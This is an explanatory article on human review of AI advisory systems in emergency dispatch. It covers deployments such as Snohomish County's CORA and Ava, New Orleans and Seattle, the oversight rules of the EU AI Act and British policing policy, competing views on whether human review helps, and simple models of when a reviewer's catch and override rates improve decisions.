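# Human oversight of AI advisory systems in emergency decisions: trust, decision quality and error detection

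## Who gives, reviews and acts on the advice

Emergency services in several countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise the people who handle emergencies. The software flags possible cardiac arrests during calls, suggests which callers can wait, recommends treatments, and reports gunshots and fires that sensors detect. An *advisory system* is an AI system that recommends, flags or ranks but does not act. In most deployments a person reviews its output before anyone acts on it, and agencies tend to point to that person when the public asks about mistakes. Whether the person improves the decision depends a good deal on what they can see, how much time they have, and what they are allowed to change.

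### One call from start to finish

Suppose a woman calls 911 because her father has collapsed and is making a snoring noise. While the dispatcher asks whether he is awake, an advisory system transcribes the call, compares it with patterns from earlier calls and displays an alert on the dispatcher's screen. Slow, snoring gasps can be a sign of cardiac arrest, though families often mistake them for breathing.

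The dispatcher is the *reviewer*, the person who sees the system's advice and can accept, change or block it. She might ask one more question, or dismiss the alert because the daughter insists that he is breathing. Here she accepts it, sends an ambulance at the highest priority and tells the daughter to start chest compressions. The paramedics and the daughter are *responders*, the people who act on the reviewer's instructions. None of them has seen the alert, and they may not know that software influenced those instructions.

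Larger centres split the dispatcher's work between a call-taker, who speaks to the caller, and a dispatcher, who sends the vehicles. Either can review the AI system's advice.

### Four places to put a person

The kitchen call is an example of a *prompt*, meaning advice that appears in front of a reviewer who is already handling the case. Snohomish County 911, a centre north of Seattle that serves about 900,000 residents, uses a prompt called CORA. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*, CORA follows the conversation and ticks off the details that the dispatcher has collected, but never speaks to the caller. The dispatcher hears the same call and would have to make the same judgement without the software. The danger is that she stops keeping her own tally and doesn't ask for a detail that CORA has wrongly ticked off. The cardiac arrest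 alerts that dispatchers in Copenhagen received were also prompts.

Outsiders cannot easily tell when software is running behind a call. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). A 2019 memo had warned that such a system could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race. The warning had not been addressed when live use began in 2023, as FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported, and experts have called on the department to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation. If a system errs more often on accented speech, its reviewers get more bad advice about callers with accents, and an average error rate will not show the difference.

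In a *filter* arrangement, advice reaches responders only if a reviewer passes it on. Gunshot detection often works this way. Microphones pick up a bang, software classifies it, and an analyst listens to the recording before police receive an alert. The analyst has no caller to question. He also reviews only what the software reports, so he can stop a false alarm but cannot catch a shooting that the software missed.

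The other two arrangements let the system deal with some members of the public directly. In one, it handles routine calls and passes suspected emergencies to a person. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, describes voice assistants and chatbots that help prioritise calls, take reports and point callers to other services. Snohomish County has had such an assistant, Ava, on its non-emergency line since late 2024, after non-emergency calls rose 90% in five years. People still answer every 911 call. Ava has processed more than 200,000 calls. It went live on the day of a severe windstorm, and in the first 48 hours the line took roughly 2,500 calls, three times the normal volume. Ava immediately transferred 149 of them, about 6%, to dispatchers as potential emergencies. One came from a woman whose husband had an underlying health condition and was stuck in a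 chair lift between floors.

The count of 149 transfers doesn't show how many were real emergencies, or how many real emergencies were among the other 2,350 or so calls. A person may also review those other calls, but only later. When FOX 13 Seattle made a mock call about a car parked in a fire lane, Ava ended by promising that a dispatcher would review the report and follow up if needed. A later review may be too late for a heart attack that the caller described badly.

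Figures from other centres also measure how much work AI saved the staff, but not whether it sorted calls correctly. In NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a fact sheet from the telecommunications arm of the US Department of Commerce, the 911 director of Monterey County, California, reports that an AI system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them, or 30%, with no call-taker involved. A later NTIA study, which drew on four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders, reported that non-emergency call volume fell by an average of 36% in Monterey County and by up to 40% at Jeffcom 911 in Colorado. To check the AI's accuracy, someone would have to review the calls it closed.

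In the last arrangement, the system acts when no call-taker is free. New Orleans has used such a system on 911 calls for about two years. According to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026), it acts only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. The system then works out whether the caller means the same crash. If so, it can give information or an update; otherwise, it routes the call to a person. The city's 911 director, Karl Fasold, told NTIA that centres commonly start with non-emergency calls, but his started with crash calls because it wanted a quick return.

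No one reviews the New Orleans system's decision while the caller is on the line. People did their reviewing beforehand, when they chose the two conditions it applies. A second collision fifty metres from the first would meet both conditions, so the right decision would depend on how well the system distinguishes the two collisions. The fair comparison is with a caller waiting in a queue, because the system is designed for times when no call-taker is available.

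Researchers often place such arrangements on a ten-level scale of automation. Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) summarise the scale in *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*: level 1 covers tools under manual control, levels 2 to 4 cover systems that filter and suggest choices, levels 5 and 6 cover agents that act under human control, and levels 7 and up cover agents outside human control. CORA suggests choices, so it falls within levels 2 to 4. The scale ranks how much the machine does but doesn't cover whether the reviewer has her own information, which may matter as much for catching errors.

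### Trust is a belief, reliance is a behaviour

*Trust* is a person's belief that the advice is dependable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is how far a person's actions follow the advice. The two can differ. A dispatcher who distrusts a system may still follow it because her supervisor audits every alert she dismisses, while another who speaks well of it may seldom look at the screen.

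A simulation by Grace and colleagues shows why having a person act on an AI's advice does not replace human review or ensure good results. Twenty-five people with no first aid training entered a cubicle with a mannequin that was bleeding from the shoulder. An early version of ChatGPT, acting as a 911 call-taker, gave them spoken instructions that no human reviewed. The instructions were inconsistent. ChatGPT told 96% of participants to apply pressure but only 72% to maintain it, and it sometimes suggested steps, such as a tourniquet, that can do harm in the wrong situation. Participants did not challenge the system. None gave it a command, and few asked it questions.

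Only five of the 25 participants controlled the bleeding. They averaged 18.0 on a trust questionnaire scored from 5 to 25, while the twenty who failed averaged 18.6. The groups are too small for this difference to mean anything, but the people for whom the advice worked did not report more trust than the others. The experiment did not include a human call-taker for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have questioned a person more than they questioned the software.

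### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer can follow advice that is wrong, which is *overreliance*, or reject advice that is right, which is *underreliance*. Overreliance often results from *automation bias*, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. A reviewer with this bias may act on the machine's errors or miss what it fails to report.

Each error has its own measure. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong advice that the reviewer corrects. The *wrongful override rate* is the share of correct advice that the reviewer rejects. A study that reports only one of these rates can mislead badly, because a reviewer who rejected every alarm would stop all the false ones but also all the true ones.

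An alert system's *sensitivity* is the share of true emergencies that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of cases without the emergency that it leaves unflagged. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are true, and it depends heavily on how rare the emergency is.

In a hypothetical example, a centre takes 10,000 calls, 100 of which concern a cardiac arrest. The system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 90 of the arrests and 5% of the other 9,900 calls, or 495 false alerts. Only 90 of its 585 alerts are true. A reviewer then filters the alerts, catching 80% of the false ones and wrongly overriding 10% of the true ones.

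| | System alone | After the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts passed on | 90 | 81 |
| False alerts passed on | 495 | 99 |
| Arrests missed | 10 | 19 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 45% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 81% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |

Responders now get alerts that are three times as likely to be true, but the number of missed arrests has nearly doubled. The reviewer could not catch the ten arrests that the system never flagged. A dispatcher who received the same advice as a prompt would be on those calls herself and might recognise some of the arrests.

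### What is different about an emergency

Whether the reviewer in the table did any good depends on how much harm each kind of error does. He removed 396 false alerts and lost nine true ones, or 44 false alerts for each true one. If missing an arrest is more than 44 times as bad as sending help to someone who does not need it, the centre would have been better off without him, even before counting any delay he caused. Most people would value a life above 44 wasted ambulance trips, but an ambulance on a wasted trip is unavailable for other calls, and responders who meet mostly false alarms may start to hurry less. In emergencies the two errors are seldom close to equally harmful, and which one is worse can differ between a cardiac arrest and a suspected gunshot.

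The most obvious difference is time. A radiologist who doubts a program's reading of a scan can often look again or ask a colleague, but a dispatcher has a few seconds to judge a program's advice while someone is shouting on the phone.

The call-taker also works from partial information. Callers panic, misjudge what they see, or speak a language she does not. Some cannot speak freely. TechSpot quoted a reader who asked what an AI would make of a caller who has to pretend to order a pizza. In New Orleans, machine translation covers a call until a human interpreter joins. Until then, a call-taker who does not know the language has little way to check the translation.

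Dispatchers also often learn the correct diagnosis late or never. A dispatcher who dismisses a cardiac arrest alert because she thinks the patient has fainted will have moved on to other calls before a doctor examines him. Unless someone reports back, she never finds out whether the alert was right, which makes it hard for her to learn when to rely on the system. Researchers have the same difficulty. To fill in the "arrests missed" row for a real centre, they would have to trace what happened to patients in the 9,415 calls that raised no alert.

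For these reasons, results from calmer work should be applied to emergencies with care. Grace and colleagues warn that findings about human-AI teams in settings where errors do little harm, such as games, may not apply where mistakes injure people.

### How common these systems are

Some years ago, the news service Stateline found that fewer than a dozen localities in seven US states were using or testing AI in their 911 centres, according to a summary by NCJA, a criminal justice association. By December 2026, 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to Carey (2026), in *Survey*, which reports on 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents wanted AI to start with the routine work of transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating. They broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

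SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) gives a higher figure for what appears to be the same survey, with the same three priorities. "Exploring" may include centres that have only read about AI. SecurityInfoWatch names the organisations behind the research as APCO International, an association for people who work in emergency communications, and RapidSOS, which supplies technology to 911 centres and so has a commercial interest in the subject. APCO has closer ties to the industry than a neutral pollster would. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* announces a partnership with an industry council to promote responsible use of AI, and another with a company whose AI product will carry APCO's protocols. APCO is also drafting a best-practice standard for AI in emergency centres.

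It is unclear how the two sponsors recruited the 740 respondents. People interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, and several respondents may work at the same centre, so the percentages are a weak guide to American 911 centres as a whole. The 42% also includes centres that are trying out transcription software and centres that have not bought anything yet, so it does not measure how many have a reviewer checking an AI system's advice about emergencies.

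## Four views on human review

Legislators and police chiefs have mostly decided that a person must stay in charge of emergency decisions, but researchers who study how people supervise machines are much less sure that this protects anyone. There are four main views on human review. Few people hold the same view for every kind of emergency, and some of the strongest critics of review as agencies practise it would welcome a better version.

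### A person must decide

One argument for a human decision-maker is that the reviewer can know things the software does not. A dispatcher may hear a child crying in the background, remember that the same number called ten minutes ago, or know that the bridge on the fastest route is closed, and she can ask the caller another question. Software that works from a transcript lacks this information and cannot ask questions unless someone has built those capabilities in. It will also eventually receive a call unlike any its makers planned for. A person can often see that a suggestion is absurd even when she does not know how the software produced it.

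The other reason is responsibility. If a man dies because a centre ranked his call too low, his family can ask the person who made that decision to explain it. An inquest can question that person, and their employer can retrain or dismiss them. Nobody can do any of this to a program. This argument is strongest for the police, who may arrive armed. *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025) says, "Accountability is about people with power using it properly". CENTRIC, a British security research centre, wrote the guidance for chief officers and the bodies that oversee them.

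British police have made this view their policy. On 28 September 2023, every member of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which brings together the heads of UK forces, endorsed the council's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023). Anyone who develops or uses AI in policing must give "due regard" to its principles, a weaker duty than obeying them. According to CENTRIC's summary of the covenant, a human must be the ultimate decision-maker for any AI that affects the public, and a person or an automatic mechanism must be able to stop the AI if its outputs go wrong.

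The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, states the same rule more plainly. Under its *Deciding when to use AI* (2025), a person makes the final decision with the AI's advice, aware of the AI's risks and limitations. Its *Data ethics principles* apply the rule to any decision that might affect an individual, a group or a community, including those made on nearly every emergency call.

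The policy is less clear about what counts as a decision. According to UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI*, the covenant groups live triage of 999 calls with automated data checks, as work that serves organisational effectiveness and workforce planning. The College of Policing suggests that forces with little experience of AI start with uses further from the front line, such as software that analyses voice calls and routes requests. But sending a call to the wrong queue can delay help, just as a bad dispatch decision can. A force could have a person approve every dispatch and still let software determine which callers that person hears first.

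Judging by Carey's survey, American emergency staff agree with the British chiefs, but people whose jobs are at stake are not neutral on the question.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has put human oversight into law. Its AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and lists them in *Annex III* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, set priorities among dispatches, or triage emergency patients. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), explains to call centres that the Act allows these systems but attaches conditions to them.

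The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets the condition on oversight. Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system, such as ambulance services, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

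Article 14 requires that people be able to step in, not that they approve each output. The British covenant goes further and requires a person to make the decision. In New Orleans, software handles some crash calls alone when every call-taker is busy. Such an arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the covenant, but it might satisfy Article 14 if a supervisor could monitor the system and switch it off. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses. The Act does not require this for emergency calls, and a centre would struggle to do it with a caller on the line.

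The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026, and its *Essential Services* uses examples from emergency response to show what point 5(d) covers. Software that listens to a call, compares it with earlier calls and helps the call-taker spot a life-threatening emergency is high-risk, even though the call-taker makes the decision. The cardiac arrest alert in the kitchen call fits that description. Software that ranks calls waiting in a queue is also high-risk. Software that transcribes a bad line and picks out keywords is not, so long as it does not evaluate or classify the call. Snohomish County's CORA would be close to that boundary if it operated in Europe, because a checklist of what the caller has mentioned resembles transcription until it starts to influence how urgent the call seems.

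These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the rules for emergency calls, dispatch and triage apply from 2 December 2027. A system already in service on that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A public dispatch centre that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

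### Review gives false assurance

Critics of these rules think lawmakers have given reviewers a job that people do badly, and have written the rest of the law on the assumption that it gets done.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, makes the fullest version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and some require that officials' involvement be meaningful. All of them depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong and correct it without undoing what it gets right. Green reviewed the research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that they mostly cannot do this. They defer to bad advice, and when they override the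 algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

Green thinks a check that does not work can be worse than none because it makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency criticized for buying a biased tool can reply that the tool only advises, and the vendor can reply that the agency should have checked the output. In Seattle, having a dispatcher on the line would not address the bias that the 2019 memo warned about, because someone who hears one call at a time cannot see that errors are more common for one group of callers.

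One of the European Commission's examples comes close to what Green describes. It involves software that interprets wildfire and flood data to help a fire service decide in advance where to station crews. Point 5(d) covers this use, but the Commission treats the software as exempt from the high-risk duties because it only prepares an assessment that human analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm. The software is therefore regulated less partly because people are expected to check it. If commanders nearly always accept its ranking, the exemption depends on a check that rarely changes the decision.

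In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish asks who takes the blame when such a check fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator absorbs the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. Early accounts still focused on operator error. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice in flying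 by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do so.

A dispatcher could easily end up in the same position. Suppose she dismisses a cardiac arrest alert and the patient dies. The log records that the system was right and that she overrode it, but probably not that she had six seconds to decide or that 85% of her alerts were false, as in the hypothetical centre with 585 alerts. If she instead accepts a false alert, and the ambulance is then unavailable for a real emergency, the log records her approval.

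Critics also doubt that the Act's references to automation bias will achieve much. A reviewer may know that people over-trust machines and still be unable to tell which alerts are wrong. A specialist quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, observed that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes further and objects that the Act relies on human oversight with no evidence that it works. That objection is too strong, because much of Green's evidence comes from tasks unlike emergency dispatch, and reviewers in some control rooms may do well even if people do badly on average.

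Those who want a person to decide can reply that a dead man's family is no better off if nobody made the decision. Elish does not really answer this, because she shows that the wrong person may take the blame but not who should take it. Green would make the agency responsible before it switches anything on. It would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review and approval. A dispatcher might well still see every alert under his scheme, but her agency could not cite her presence as a safeguard until it had shown that she catches errors.

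### Review should give way to a better system

If people check machines badly, another response is to stop asking them to do it wherever the machine makes better decisions. Engineers and psychologists who study control rooms have discussed this for decades. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers bring in a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that it decides correctly. She called this an impossible task, because if the computer weighs more information than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

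In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens were wary of handing high-risk decisions to machines, because a person who has stopped making a decision becomes slower to notice when the machine gets it wrong. But they made an exception for cases in which a human has no time to respond. When instruments detect certain serious faults in a nuclear reactor, control rods drop into the core and shut it down without human approval, because waiting for an operator to confirm the fault would add delay when delay does the most harm.

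The best-known case comes from aviation, where the machine only gave advice. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. TCAS follows fixed rules and is not AI in the modern sense, but the pilots faced the same choice as any reviewer with seconds to act on a machine's advice.

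The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, its TCAS instructed the crew to climb. One of the pilots pointed out the contradiction, and a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending. The crew of the 757 were also descending, as their own TCAS had instructed. The controller did not know what instructions either system had issued and repeated his own to the Tupolev. About half a minute later the planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

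The Tupolev's crew had poor guidance. German investigators found that international procedures on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory at the time, and the Tupolev's flight manual described the controller as the main protection against collision. Seventeen months before the collision, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's mistaken order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb.

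International Civil Aviation Organization procedures now explicitly require pilots to follow a TCAS command to climb or descend at once, even if the controller has told them to do the opposite. Pilots still fly the aircraft, but they may refuse the command only if obeying it would endanger the aircraft, and even then they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once they have reported the command, the controller must not try to change their flight path until they report that the conflict is over. The rule also prevents a problem that one crew's good judgement cannot, because each crew's safety depends on what the other crew does. A pilot who overrides TCAS for a sensible reason can still cause a collision.

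Supporters of this view would like emergency services to adopt similar rules where the evidence justifies them. A centre might, for example, send the nearest ambulance automatically as soon as a highly reliable alert appeared, while the call-taker carried on with her questions. She could call the ambulance back if she learned that the patient was awake and talking, but her doubts would no longer delay the response. Such a rule makes most sense when the first step is easy to reverse, which is much less true of sending armed police to an address.

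The comparison with TCAS has limits. TCAS units measure altitude and distance directly, while a cardiac arrest detector has to infer a heart rhythm from what a frightened relative says. A system can also be more accurate than dispatchers overall and still do worse on the calls where the two disagree, which are the only calls affected by a rule about whose judgment takes priority. The Überlingen accident can also be read in two ways, as a failure to obey the machine or as a failure to give the human the staff and equipment the job needed. The controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual warning on his radar system and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not get through to him.

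European law would also make a direct copy difficult. Article 14 requires that reviewers of a high-risk system be able to override it "in any particular situation". That requirement is qualified by "as appropriate and proportionate", but a centre that ordered its dispatchers to obey every cardiac arrest alert would still have trouble reconciling the order with the article. In Britain, at least in police call centres, the order would plainly contradict the College of Policing rule that technology does not make the final decision.

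### Review works only as a safety function

The fourth view treats the reviewer roughly as an engineer treats a train's brakes. The manufacturer has to show that the brakes stop the train within a certain distance, and the operator has to maintain them and keep the train out of service if they fail a test. On this view, an agency that relies on human review should be able to state which errors the reviewer is there to catch, how many she must catch, and how many correct alerts she may reject. It should then give her the information and time she needs, test whether she meets the standard, and change the arrangement if she doesn't.

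Several bodies already ask for something like this, at least in outline. JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, concludes in *AI in policing* that human oversight "must be real, informed and supported". CENTRIC urges forces to go beyond minimum compliance checklists and calls for procedures that keep staff from accepting AI outputs uncritically. Article 26 also imposes a duty to provide training, authority and support. An ambulance service would struggle to argue that it had supported an overseer if it gave her 40 alerts an hour on top of her ordinary calls.

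The difficulty is deciding what would count as proof. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests for the EU's rules, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure whether the oversight is effective. A checklist might establish that the screen has an override button and that every dispatcher has attended a course, while an experiment would show whether dispatchers press the button on the right calls. Checklists are so much cheaper that agencies will tend to choose them unless a regulator insists on experiments.

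Some of the experiments would be large. To estimate a catch rate to within ten percentage points, a centre needs roughly 100 examples of wrong advice. The hypothetical centre in the previous section produces 495 false alerts in every 10,000 calls, so it would collect 100 of those quickly. But its system misses only ten cardiac arrests in as many calls. To find out how often dispatchers recognise an arrest when the software doesn't flag it, the centre would need about 100,000 calls and their medical outcomes. Staged calls would take less time, but dispatchers may behave differently when nobody's life is at risk.

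Suppliers in Europe do not yet have an official figure for how good their customers' reviewers must be. The Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if it conforms to certain published technical standards, called harmonised standards. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerned how suppliers manage quality. The missing standards were one reason lawmakers postponed the duties.

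Critics of this view fairly object that "review works if you do it properly" is almost impossible to refute, because any failure can be blamed on poor design. The view can be tested only if its supporters set a pass mark in advance and accept the consequences when a centre misses it. If tests show that dispatchers catch few errors, Green would want the agency to reconsider whether to use the system at all. Those who favour giving way to better systems would let a sufficiently accurate one act without waiting for approval. Supporters of designed review would instead change the screen, the staffing or the training and test again, and some trials of design changes give them reason to hope. Nobody seems to have settled how many times they should try before giving up.

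### Where the views part

Part of this dispute is about values. Someone who believes that a human being must answer for a decision about life and death may hold that belief even if reviewers make outcomes slightly worse, and no experiment will show that person to be mistaken. Most of the argument, however, depends on facts that researchers can measure:

1. **Do reviewers catch wrong advice?** The argument that a dispatcher's extra knowledge protects callers needs a respectable catch rate. Green's argument predicts a low one, especially when the reviewer has no information of her own.

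2. **Do reviewers reject correct advice?** The more often they overrule a system that was right, the stronger the case for a rule like the one for TCAS. Seattle's dispatch prompts are among the few sources of evidence from live calls.

3. **What does review cost in time?** Time matters in two ways, since review can delay help and hurry can make the review worse. If a check takes two seconds and stays accurate under pressure, there is little reason to drop it. If it takes a minute, even a careful reviewer may do more harm than good.

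4. **Does review make responders trust the advice?** Agencies often assume that police officers and paramedics will act more readily on an alert that a person has checked. If they do, and the check is weak, review spreads the false assurance that critics complain of. If responders pay no attention to whether anyone checked, review has to justify itself entirely by the errors it removes.

5. **Can better design make review work?** Supporters of designed review need to show that changes to screens, staffing or training raise the catch rate without also raising wrongful overrides or delay. If the gains are small, or disappear outside the laboratory, agencies will have to choose among the other three views.

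## When a reviewer improves the decision

A reviewer can catch most of a system's mistakes and still make decisions worse overall, because she may also reject correct advice. Whether she helps depends on how often the system is wrong, how often she catches its mistakes and how often she overrides it when it is right.

### The basic condition

Suppose a system advises on a choice between two actions, such as sending an ambulance now or letting the caller wait. Its advice is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer has a catch rate *c* and a wrongful override rate *o*. With only two actions, rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right action, and rejecting correct advice to the wrong one.

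Errors can then reach responders in two ways. The reviewer lets wrong advice through in e(1 − c) of all cases, and she turns correct advice into a wrong decision in (1 − e)o of them. Adding the two gives the error rate after review:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

Review helps if this total is smaller than e, the error rate without her. Multiplying out and cancelling e leaves a short condition:

e × c > (1 − e) × o

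The left side is the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects a mistake, and the right side is the share in which she introduces one. Three invented examples show how small changes can reverse which share is larger.

| | Original case | More accurate system | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's error rate (e) | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Catch rate (c) | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Wrongful override rate (o) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
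| Mistakes corrected per 1,000 cases | 60 | 18 | 30 |
| Mistakes introduced per 1,000 cases | 45 | 48.5 | 45 |
| Error rate after review | 8.5% | about 6% | 11.5% |

In the original case, the reviewer reduces the error rate from 10% to 8.5%. When the centre buys a better system, the same reviewer doubles its error rate, from 3% to about 6%. Her skill is unchanged, but she has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct advice to wrongly change. The centre still benefits from the purchase, since 6% is lower than 8.5%, but it would benefit more if she stopped reviewing. In the last case, she rushes and catches half as many errors, and the error rate rises to 11.5%.

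Dividing both sides of the condition by e × o gives c/o > (1 − e)/e. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice. At an error rate of 3% she must be more than 32 times as likely, and at 1% more than 99 times. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors must reject less than 6.7% of the correct advice to improve decisions when the system is wrong 10% of the time, and less than 0.6% when it is wrong 1% of the time. A reviewer who overrides at random rejects wrong and correct advice equally often, so she helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

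A more accurate system therefore needs a more selective reviewer, and people may not adjust without help. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people performed a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. The more useful the aid was, the less efficiently they used it.

Reviewers can fall well short of this condition. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and correct advice in 20.8%, which raised the error rate from the AI's 25% to about 36%. They were only 1.4 times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice, and needed to be more than three times as likely to improve on the AI. Nobody was in danger and the participants were not car dealers, so the study doesn't show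 how selective dispatchers are.

An agency cannot judge from the number of overrides alone whether a reviewer improves decisions. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) defines final accuracy as the share of cases in which people accept correct advice plus the share in which they override wrong advice. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a system is right two-thirds of the time and people follow two-thirds of its advice. Their final accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third they reject.

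When more than two actions are possible, a reviewer who spots a mistake still has to find the right alternative, as when a paramedic rightly rejects a suggested drug and must choose another treatment. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), a paper from the late 1980s that reappeared online in 2013, works through an example. The aid is right 70% of the time and its user, working alone, 60%. She considers each suggestion and accepts half of them, regardless of whether they are right. This leaves her less time for the problems where she declines, and her accuracy on those drops to 40%. Together they get 55% right, worse than either alone. If she could accept 70% of the good suggestions and only 30% of the bad ones, the total would rise to 66%, still below the 70% she would get by accepting everything.

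### Unequal harms and the cost of waiting

So far every error has counted the same. To allow for unequal harm, let H be the average harm of the mistakes the reviewer corrects and h the average harm of those she introduces. Review then helps if

e × c × H > (1 − e) × o × h

If the 1,000 cases in the original example are all alerts and 100 of them are false, the reviewer rejects 60 false alerts and 45 true ones. This is an improvement only if a missed emergency is less than 1.33 times as bad as a false alarm, which few people would accept. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, she has to be more than 90 times as likely to reject a false alert as a true one to improve the decisions, compared with nine times if the two errors are equally bad.

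Review can also be worthwhile because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the more accurate system has marked 1,000 callers as able to wait, and 30 of them are emergencies. The reviewer moves 18 of those up the queue, along with 48 or 49 people who could have waited. This doubles the number of errors, but review is still worthwhile if a missed emergency is more than 2.7 times as bad as an unnecessary ambulance. A reviewer with the same catch and override rates can therefore make decisions worse when she is cancelling alerts but improve them when she is looking for patients the software ranked too low.

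Delay adds a cost to every case she checks, including those where she agrees with the system. If a check takes t seconds and each second does an average harm d, the condition becomes

e × c × H > (1 − e) × o × h + d × t

In the original case, with all errors equally harmful, a ten-second check on 1,000 cases adds 10,000 seconds of waiting and prevents 15 errors, or about 11 minutes of waiting, spread over 67 people, for each error prevented. The more harm waiting does, the more of the system's errors the reviewer must catch to break even. She must catch 45% with no delay and 55% if each ten-second wait does 1% as much harm as an error. At 2%, she must catch 65%, which is more than the 60% she does catch.

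The extra term applies only when somebody waits for her, so it all but disappears if the ambulance has already left.

### Reviewing only the alerts

An analyst who filters gunshot alerts never hears the shootings that the software missed, so he cannot raise sensitivity. Sensitivity after review equals the software's sensitivity multiplied by the share of true alerts he passes on. If the software detects 90% of shootings, a perfect analyst would keep sensitivity at 90%, but real analysts lower it because they reject some true alerts.

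Reviewers can catch the errors an AI misses only if they also check the cases it didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews with and without this extra check for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable payment errors instead of all of them, the number of jurisdictions that reached the study's target fell from 21 to 17 if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review. Adding the ordinary review made the process more vulnerable to mistakes about flagged cases, because nobody looked at those again.

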